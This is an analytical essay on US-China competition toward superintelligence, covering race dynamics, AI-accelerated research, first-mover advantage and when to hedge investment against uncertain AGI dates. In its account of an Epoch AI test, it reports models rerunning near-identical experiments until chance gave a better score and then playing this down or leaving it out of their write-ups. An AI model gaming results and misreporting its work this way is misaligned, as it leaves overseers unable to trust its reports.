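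Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States chases the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. The comparison doesn't fit building superintelligence well, because the technology doesn't require two countries. It fits better for building superintelligence safely, since one country can't guarantee safety while another is rushing. Graylin has had a long career helping American companies build businesses in China, so he might be expected to favor less confrontation.

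Public evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants AI throughout its economy and wants to have the best models, but it isn't acting as though everything depends on when AGI arrives. Some Chinese companies might like to act that way. The larger uncertainty is how fast Beijing would change course if it decided that AGI was close. Graylin, who argues against a race, accepts that the state can redirect companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake.

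### How each country's fear feeds the other's

AI companies have a commercial reason to emphasize the Chinese threat. Graylin summarizes their argument as "we can't be regulated because if we slow down, China won't". Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, replies that Beijing regulated AI and Chinese AI companies then grew rapidly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks any regulation would make the United States lose the race, but a weaker one to Johnson, who was talking about a moratorium. It also doesn't prove that China's rules were harmless, since its companies might have grown even faster without them.

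Some of the warnings come at politically useful moments. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report during Trump's meeting with Xi in May 2026 arguing that Chinese labs could use loopholes in export controls to get within a few months of American models. Anthropic may well have been right, but it would also benefit if Washington limited its foreign competitors, so officials should check such claims against other evidence.

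Official talk of leadership helps the companies raise money. An investor who hears the treasury secretary say that everything else depends on AI can reasonably expect Washington to help with power supplies and permits, and perhaps to rescue the companies if the boom fails. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-center plan, at the White House in January 2025, although OpenAI and its partners were to supply the money. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese essay on AI and world order, nonetheless presents Stargate as part of an American state effort to consolidate the country's advantage. A Chinese official who believes that has a reason to spend more, and American companies can then cite the Chinese spending.

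In Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries, a false belief can start a race. If a catastrophe would bring a shared loss of 40, each country should hold back only if it is at least 71% confident that the other will. Suppose both are holding back, and each is 80% confident that the other will continue to. A mistaken intelligence report then cuts American confidence to 60%, and the United States accelerates. China sees this and accelerates too, which makes the report look correct to American officials. If the shared loss were 400, 60% confidence would be more than enough for the United States to keep holding back.

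### The race against a German bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of Germany, which was not close to building one. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Szilard helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. The Manhattan Project that followed cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022).

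Germany decided against a full-scale program in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the program, couldn't rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. The American project achieved its first chain reaction six months later, so it did most of its work after Germany had dropped out.

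The Americans didn't know that Germany was nowhere near a bomb until late 1944, when an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg that showed it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project after learning that Germany had given up, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

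Belfield thinks the scientists' fear may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is a guess about what would have happened without the project, and it gives little weight to British scientists, who had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The fear was also reasonable in 1939, when Germany had excellent physicists and a uranium program. The later decisions are harder to defend as a race against Germany, because the project continued at full speed after the fear of a German bomb had gone. Soviet spies also took enough information from the project to help the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949.

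The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Air Force and the CIA expected it to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories made missiles "like sausages". Alibaba's talk of superintelligence could also be a boast, aimed at customers.

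Belfield chose cases in which the feared race wasn't real, and he acknowledges that people have also underestimated rivals. American experts had expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. Belfield's cases are a good reason to check what a rival is doing, but they can't show how often a feared rival turns out to be harmless.

China also differs from wartime Germany in that its ability to build the technology isn't in doubt. It has strong AI models, many of which anyone can download. If Americans are mistaken about China, the mistake would therefore concern its aims and how much effort it is making.

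The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany, but China would probably notice an American crash program for AGI. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued against such a program. They warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack (Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Wang now runs AI at Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. A lead might also be harder to keep than in 1945. Graylin points out that software and know-how are much harder to secure than large amounts of fissile material.

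Unlike the atomic bomb, AI has paying customers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest more than 2% of American GDP in 2026, over five times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and much of that money serves businesses that want AI now. Most of the construction would continue even if the US government learned that China had no interest in AGI. It would also be difficult to learn this. American analysts corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union by counting missiles, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training an AGI or answering questions for a bank.

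## How much would it cost to finish second?

Even if the United States can't find out whether China is trying to reach AGI first, it can still ask how much it would lose if China succeeded, and the case for racing depends on the answer. In Abraham and colleagues' model of two countries, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, so its expected gain is 30% of the difference between first and second prize. Suppose first prize is worth 100 and a race would bring a shared loss of 40. The last column shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

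| Value of second place | Gain from accelerating | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.5 | 71% |
| 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 80 | 6 | 15% |

Tan's model resembles the first row because the follower wins almost nothing. Someone who thinks the third row is more realistic should rarely want to race.

### How a few months could decide everything

A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit of reaching a capability before anyone else. The argument that AGI would bring a decisive one is that AI would speed up AI research, and each better model would speed it up further. Rivals would fail to copy the results in time, and the leader would turn its better AI into economic or military power before anyone could respond.

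The best evidence that AI speeds up research is METR's study of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this implies a much larger change in researchers' work, because a company's progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms alone have doubled the overall pace, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, uses a range of 2 to 3 because the estimates are uncertain.

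Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor has sped up, labor must have sped up 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup, so a rival without similar models probably couldn't match it by hiring either.

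Whether the speed-up compounds depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and every round doubles the speed of research. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and any number of rounds would fit into four years. If each round needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and progress slows down. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

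A lead can matter more as research speeds up, even if it stays the same length. If a Chinese developer follows the same path as an American one six months later, it is six months of progress behind at the old pace of research. At twice that pace, the gap equals a year of the old progress, and at ten times the pace it equals five years. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion worry about leads that sound trivial. But the gap shrinks again once progress slows, so the leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted.

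### Is AI research really speeding up?

METR's estimate is highly uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redaction matters because the argument for a decisive lead depends on the acceleration continuing.

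In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pushed back the AI Futures Project's forecast of fully automated coding by three to five years, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's study has since reversed that expectation.

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

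In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

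Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in its gains, even though they come no faster than before. The four Gemini 4 models Google released between October 13 and November 18 are weak evidence of how fast the frontier is moving, because they differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth. An executive also has reason to sound impressive in an interview. The October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes measurements that contradict it.

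Current models are much weaker at doing research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human technique that the models had never seen. Sol achieved at most 35% of that technique's gains, and only 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they played this down or left it out when they wrote up their results.

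Newer models that had probably read the published paper during training still fell short of its results, so the models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covered only one technique, and the models were weaker than the ones Anthropic uses internally. The result doesn't contradict METR, because an assistant can make a good researcher much faster without being able to replace one. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI is at the rest.

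### Why a lead might not last

A fast follower lets others make a breakthrough and then copies it quickly and cheaply. Chinese developers have been good at this. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) writes that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the lead fell to months, and after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026, it seemingly fell to weeks. Chow is a journalist summarizing opinion in Washington, not measuring the gap, and Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published the article.

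The gap between released models also understates the American lead. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had barely sped up, and that the acceleration is clear only when its unreleased models are included. If American companies keep their best models for their own research, a Chinese model could be weeks behind the best public model but many months behind the best model in existence.

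Theft could shorten even that lead. Lifland and colleagues warn that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. If a few pages of findings could help rivals that much, the lead must depend partly on secrets, which can leak.

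Chips are much harder to steal in large numbers. Kahl estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, having a seventh of the compute for experiments would slow algorithmic research by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of 7. A thief with a seventh of the compute could also run only a seventh as many copies of a stolen American model, so if AI did the labor too, research would be seven times slower.

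Those shares exaggerate the advantage of any one developer, though. Companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and competing American labs divide up the American share. If five labs split it equally, each would have 14% of the world's compute, not much more than the 10% Beijing could in theory pool in a single project. The American lead would be decisive only if the companies pooled their compute or one of them pulled far ahead.

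Waiting also makes AI cheaper to use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls 13-fold a year. If that continues, a task that costs $100 today will cost about $28 in six months and less than $8 in a year. A country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and factories might do better to let others pay the early prices. But the estimate covers the cost of using models, not training them, and falling costs also help the leader, which can run more automated researchers on the same chips.

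### From better AI to national power

A lasting lead in AI models matters to others only if it makes the leading country stronger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that it would. A country's economic strength has always depended on its wealth and population, but AI agents could turn chips directly into labor. The country with the most chips and the best models would then have the largest workforce, and could expand it without waiting for its population to grow.

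Kahl expects a less decisive outcome, in which the United States leads in the most advanced AI services while China leads in robots and factories and spreads slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world. The best American models are already only marginally better than the best Chinese ones for drafting text, routine programming or customer service. A country in China's position hasn't lost much by being second at the frontier.

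In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the stronger chemical industry and led in much of science, but the United States became the leading economy, helped by machine tools that spread through many industries and by a large supply of ordinary engineers. Japan's success in electronics led many people in the 1980s to expect it to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

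Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favor China. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading new technology than its research record suggests, and the ambitious targets in its AI Plus policy don't prove otherwise.

The main objection to Ding's theory is that AI might spread faster than the technologies Ding studied. Those took decades, partly because people had to learn to use them, but AI that could do the work of engineers might help to install itself. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that this would be quick. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, change how the armed forces work and settle thousands of small disagreements. Ding's theory is probably right about AI that remains a tool people have to adopt, but it is a much weaker guide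 to AI that could run whole companies by itself.

### What a winner could do to a nuclear-armed rival

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of military advantage. A country might be able to destroy a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon but still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. Or it might escape nuclear deterrence by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defense that works. They call the second kind a strategic monopoly and compare it to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

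Fearon thinks a strategic monopoly is very unlikely. To disarm a rival with a secure arsenal, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment, and could never rehearse. If the attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% certain to work, all of them would work only 37% of the time. The defender could make the attack harder with decoys, random movements and control systems cut off from outside networks. Russia could move its missile submarines to Lake Baikal if the oceans became transparent, and a country facing perfect missile defense could smuggle bombs in instead.

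AI-driven economic growth also wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

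People who expect superintelligence may reply that Fearon underestimates what it could invent. Fearon accepts that highly effective mind control would change everything, but regards it as fanciful. Fearon adds that if AI could do anything, racing to build it wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a good answer to unlimited speculation, but it is less convincing if the leader gains years of progress within months, because countermeasures exist but the defender needs time to build them.

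Finishing second could also harm a country even if it isn't conquered. Fearon thinks the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival cares less about, and mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could help. Countries without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally have no nuclear deterrent to protect them, so second place might be tolerable for the United States or China but disastrous for a smaller state.

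A rival might also try to stop the leader from finishing. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bid for a monopoly would threaten other states whether it succeeded or failed, since they would face either a dominant rival or an AI that nobody controlled. Those states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project by corrupting its training runs, hacking its data centers or, in the extreme case, bombing them. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered similar action to cripple China's nuclear program.

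Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. This seems too confident. A missile launch is obvious, but METR needed weeks of privileged access to estimate the speed of research at one willing company. A foreign government could easily strike too late, or at a project that wasn't close to succeeding. The threat does make first place less valuable, because a leader that looks close to dominance is the most likely target. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a grab for sole control, but they still want countries to compete by making their own chips and adopting AI in their armed forces.

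### What a company loses

A company that finishes second can go bankrupt in a way that a large country can't. If its customers leave for a better model, it still has to pay for the data centers it ordered. But its losses are limited to what it is worth, its engineers can find other jobs, and its shareholders can own part of the winner, as Google owns part of Anthropic. Citizens of a defeated country can't spread their risks this way.

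Companies also get more chances to recover. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would catch up from a tenth of its rival's revenue in a little over two years. OpenAI's early lead with ChatGPT was valuable, but it didn't shut out competitors.

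That record comes from a period in which several companies had similar models and sold them to everyone. A company whose AI researchers improved much faster than anyone else's could keep them to itself, and its competitors might never see the product that was beating them. Finishing second could then put a company out of business without harming its home country, because the winner might be based there too. An executive who warns that America will lose if their company slows down is confusing the company's loss with the country's.

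### What would change the estimate

For a state, finishing second is catastrophic only if research keeps accelerating, copying fails and the leader gains decisive power before others can respond. If each of these has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is one in eight. Suppose first place is worth 100, and second place is worth 5 if all three happen and 80 otherwise. The average gap between first and second is then about 29, and a state facing a shared loss of 40 should hold back if it is more than 22% confident that its rival will too. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that someone can take the possibility of a decisive lead seriously and still find the case for racing fairly weak.

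The most useful new evidence would be a study like METR's at a second company. If Google or OpenAI let outsiders measure its research and they found that its pace had also doubled, the 1.4 figure would matter less and the estimated cost of finishing second would rise. The estimate would rise further if AI began to match new human inventions in Epoch AI's test, or if METR returned to Anthropic and found that the pace had doubled again without a similar increase in chips.

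The lag of Chinese models is also useful evidence, now that at least one American company seems to have sped up. If Chinese developers remain only weeks behind through 2027, then either copying works well or the hidden American lead is small, and finishing second does little harm. If they fall a year behind while their share of the world's compute stays near 10%, the argument for a decisive lead is much stronger. Military evidence will be harder to get. But governments that thought their nuclear deterrent was in danger would probably move submarines, build decoys and rewire their command systems, and satellites could see some of that.

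## When is it better to hedge than to bet on one date?

Whether hedging is better than betting on the most likely date for AGI depends on a few numbers that supporters of hedging seldom state. Hedging seems wiser because serious forecasts are decades apart, and a planner who knew that AGI would arrive in 2028 would spend very differently from one who knew it would take until 2050.

### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

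In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI very soon and think the first country to get it will probably stay ahead for good. Marathoners expect AI to improve steadily and spread one industry at a time, perhaps without reaching AGI by 2030 or ever. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the boom to the dot-com bubble. Webster, a researcher at the American think tank Atlantic Council, counts Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as sprinters and most experts in the United States and China as marathoners.

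| Camp | What Washington should do | How it could limit the damage if the camp is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | Build huge data centers to train models, hoard chips, put AGI ahead of all other long-term defense spending | Share the cost with allies and build some data centers abroad |
| Marathoners | Spread AI through the economy, control costs, build smaller data centers near users | Invest in other technologies too, or prepare a site for a very large AGI project |
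| Skeptics | Pay for AI only where the benefit is beyond dispute, and buy more ships and missiles | Little, apart from watching what happens |

A sprint to AGI could mean canceling a new fighter jet or attack submarine program. If AGI then did not arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industrial lead. A skeptical government that turned out to be wrong would have to accept Chinese dominance or spend more on catching up than the other camps would have spent.

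Webster's advice is "Expect a Long Run, Be Ready For a Sprint." Webster thinks Washington should follow the marathoners for now, because their plan is the easiest to scale up or down. When Webster wrote this in August 2025, a sprint looked less likely than it does after METR's study of Anthropic, but the advice already allows for one. The bigger weakness is that Webster doesn't say what event should start a sprint, so two officials who accept the advice could disagree about whether the time has come. The two plans also require different data centers, and a country with many small ones near its customers can't quickly turn them into one giant site for training models.

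### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a more detailed way to plan. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the government. Their essay, first published in *Foreign Affairs*, starts from three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time at abilities that are impressive but uneven?
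- Will it be hard or easy for a rival to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or planning to imitate others and spread the results?

With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. In World One, superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. The United States might then need a new Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and the tightest export controls it can enforce. In World Eight, where the answers are reversed, AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G, private investment follows expected sales, and models that anyone can download probably dominate. The US government's main job is then to get other countries to use American and allied systems, and a Manhattan Project would be a waste.

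Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. Officials should then look for ways to avoid disaster in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and check which policies work in several worlds, which they could undo, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong. Energy supply and basic research are useful in almost every world. Export controls are far less dependable, because they matter a great deal in World One but could hurt American companies' efforts to win customers abroad if copying is easy and China is racing toward a more limited kind of AI.

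A rough calculation shows why a base case isn't enough. If an official is 70% confident in each of the three answers, and the answers are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 34%. The answers aren't fully independent, because China would probably start racing if it saw the United States reach superintelligence, and American export controls affect how hard copying is.

The framework also leaves out the date. It does not distinguish between World One in 2028 and World One in 2045. A government could build power stations and train engineers by 2045, but not by 2028, so a planner has to consider timing separately.

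### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and show the total value of each choice to a country or company, in any unit. "All-in" means spending everything on early AGI, "staged" means building part of the capacity now and preparing to add more, and "wait" means holding back until AGI is clearly close.

| Choice | AGI comes early | AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
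| All-in | 100 | −60 | 100 |
| Staged | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait | −100 | 40 | 200 |

Regret is how much less a choice yields in a given future than the best choice for that future would have. If AGI comes early, the best choice is going all-in, so staging has a regret of 100 − 70 = 30. If AGI comes late, the best choice is waiting, and staging has a regret of 40 − 20 = 20. Staging's largest regret is therefore 30, which is smaller than the largest regret of either going all-in or waiting.

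The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy, where nobody knows which model of the climate and economy is right. As its title indicates, the robust policy there was to cut emissions faster, so a hedge isn't always the moderate option.

A planner can use the minimax rule without a probability for early arrival, but one who has a probability can compare average payoffs instead. If the chance of early arrival is p, the average payoff is 160p − 60 for going all-in, 50p + 20 for staging, and 40 − 140p for waiting. Staging is better than waiting when p is above 11%, and better than going all-in when p is below 73%. Someone who thinks early arrival is 20% likely and someone who thinks it is 60% likely should both choose staging, so they can act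 without first agreeing on dates.

These results depend heavily on the payoff of 70 for staging when AGI comes early. That figure assumes that a country that staged its investment can still do well, either because it speeds up in time or because second place is tolerable. If staging instead loses the race and finishing second is ruinous, with a payoff of −50, staging has the highest average payoff only when the chance of early arrival is between about 29% and 35%. Its maximum regret rises to 150, and all-in now has the lowest maximum, at 100.

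| Payoff from staging if AGI comes early | Largest regret from staging | Chance of early arrival at which staging is best |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 11–73% |
| 30 | 70 | 13–53% |
| 0 | 100 | 17–44% |
| −50 | 150 | 29–35% |
| −60 | 160 | None |

The case for hedging therefore depends at least as much on how much the runner-up loses as on the date. In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, 70 might fit a world where copying is easy, and −50 a world where it is hard. Two people who forecast the same date can reasonably disagree about whether to hedge if they disagree about how easy copying will be.

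A planner may also be unsure which of these worlds is real. Suppose the chance that an early lead would be decisive is one in eight, the illustrative figure used for a state in the discussion of second place. Staging then yields −50 one time in eight and 70 otherwise, an average of 55. Staging is the best choice when the chance of early arrival is between 11% and 64%, nearly as wide a range as before.

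The minimax rule gives a different answer here. If the planner lists "early and decisive" as a separate future, staging has a regret of 150 in that future, and the rule selects all-in. The result would be the same if the chance of a decisive lead were one in a million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. It is useful when a planner has no idea how likely the futures are, but adding a frightening future to the list can change its answer. For a decision this large, a rough estimate of the probabilities is better than none.

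### What makes a good trigger

If AGI arrives early, staging pays off only when the planner notices in time that it is coming. That requires a trigger, which is an observable event, agreed in advance, after which the planner scales the strategy up, scales it down or changes it. Much of the best work on triggers comes from flood protection, where governments also have to make expensive investments without knowing how fast conditions will change.

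*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, decides what to watch. The programme estimates when the present defenses will no longer be good enough, then subtracts the time it takes to study, prepare and build the next ones. This gives the last date on which the government can decide, and the signal has to come before it. For example, if a dike would be too low by 2050 and replacing it takes 15 years, the government has to decide by 2035, so a warning in 2040 is five years too late.

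A good signal must be measurable and timely, with few false alarms and few missed ones. It must also convince the people in charge, and some institution must be ready to act on it. These aims conflict. Flood damage, for example, convinces everyone but comes too late. The Dutch therefore also watch global sea level, which shows a trend earlier than measurements on their own coast. They also count the alarms for closing storm-surge barriers, which are more frequent than actual closures.

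Mass job losses would be convincing evidence of AI's progress, but they would come late. The speed of research inside a leading company should change much earlier, but outsiders can hardly see it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for this and recommends that companies, governments and nonprofits share the work of collecting them. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own, so a trigger based on research speed would have to specify whose research counts and who measures it.

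Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, describe a related trade-off. Averaging flood data over 30 years gives a precise estimate, but the average is slow to reflect changes in the rivers. They also warn that two indicators that always move together give only an illusion of confirmation. AI tests carry this risk, since ten coding scores that rise together may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Those scores also provide little evidence of whether AI can run a laboratory.

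*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests two concrete triggers that should make governments rethink any plan based on AGI arriving late. One is AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The report also says annual reviews could be too slow, and its own table of indicators supports this. In April 2026 the table listed the FrontierMath problems as a test on which models were still well below experts, and five months later AI could solve nearly all of them.

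Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to keep an assessment up to date, not to trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and people argue about what each one means. But officials who are always free to reassess can keep delaying, and a government that ignored the earlier milestones may ignore the next one too.

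A reasonable compromise is to make cheap, easily reversed responses automatic and leave expensive ones to judgment. In the Netherlands, early signs of faster sea-level rise led to more research before anyone changed the building plan. An AI trigger could likewise start an independent investigation and set a deadline for a decision, without committing anyone to a sprint.

Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do, because a model that helps design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until AI affects jobs and wages, as long as the government has already built the system to deliver it, which takes years of legislation and administrative work.

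### When the signal comes too late

A signal is useless for building capacity if it arrives after construction needed to start. In July 2026 GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to a survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A buyer who ordered one today would get it in about May 2029, well over a year after the early dates in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

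Suppose a warning sign appears 24 months before AGI. Experts take three months to confirm it, the government takes six to decide, and construction takes 24. The new capacity is ready after 33 months, nine months too late. If the government had already obtained permits and ordered the equipment that takes longest to deliver, and construction then took only 12 months, the capacity would be ready three months before AGI. METR's finding suggests that three months to confirm a sign may be optimistic, since more than a year passed between the start of Anthropic's speed-up and the published estimate.

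One way to keep a staged plan workable is to order early the parts that take longest to arrive. Global Data Center Hub reports that Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them. Some responses need no construction. An AI company can move chips from serving customers to research much faster than it can build a power station, so delays hurt a plan most when it depends on new capacity.

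The worked example shows how reliable a trigger has to be. Suppose staging is worth 70 if the trigger fires in time and −50 if it doesn't. If early arrival has a 50% chance, staging beats going all-in only if the trigger works at least 58% of the time. At 25%, going all-in is a poor bet anyway, and staging beats waiting if the trigger works more than about 8% of the time. At 75%, staging isn't the best choice even with a perfect trigger. People who expect AGI soon therefore have good reason to demand much more reliable triggers before they agree to hedge.

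Long construction times also weaken the usual argument that uncertainty is a reason to wait. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) models a company whose investment takes time to complete. More uncertainty makes the company invest less when the delay is short, as the option value of waiting would suggest. If the delay is long enough, moderate uncertainty makes it invest more, though high uncertainty still discourages it. One reason is that a company that waits for good news misses the most profitable years of the boom while it builds its factory. If the company can abandon a bad project, its losses from starting early are limited.

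An intelligence explosion would leave even less time to act after the signal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) therefore recommends that governments write emergency plans in advance for sudden unemployment, international crises and a loss of control over AI. Such plans cost little to prepare and don't depend on getting the date right. In the example above, a plan can shorten the six months spent deciding, but not the wait for a transformer.

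### The case for going all in

Supporters of an all-out effort reply that a half-measure can fail whenever AGI arrives, because it is too small to win if AGI comes early and an expensive mistake if AGI comes late. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives an influential version of this argument. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. He thinks every month of lead matters for safety too, because only a country that is far ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. On this view, a hedge gives up the lead, which puts both the military advantage and safety at risk.

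Given the other payoffs in the table, staging can be the single best choice only if its payoff in the early world is above −60. If that payoff is −60 or less, a planner should go all in when early arrival is more than one-third likely and wait when it is less likely. Some projects do have payoffs like this. For example, half the chips needed to train a decisive model might bring much less than half the benefit.

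But the example also gives all-in a payoff of 100 in the early world, which assumes that spending everything guarantees first place. A rival can spend everything too, and an all-out American program might persuade China to do so. If going all in wins only half the time in the early world, and has a payoff of −50 when it loses, its average payoff there is 25. All-in is then the best choice only if early arrival is more than about 52% likely, compared with 35% before, even if staging always loses the early race. Staging also again has the smallest maximum regret, 75 compared with 100 for all-in. Anyone who wants to bet everything on an early date has to show both that the bet would probably win and that losing would be terrible.

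### When a hedge becomes an excuse

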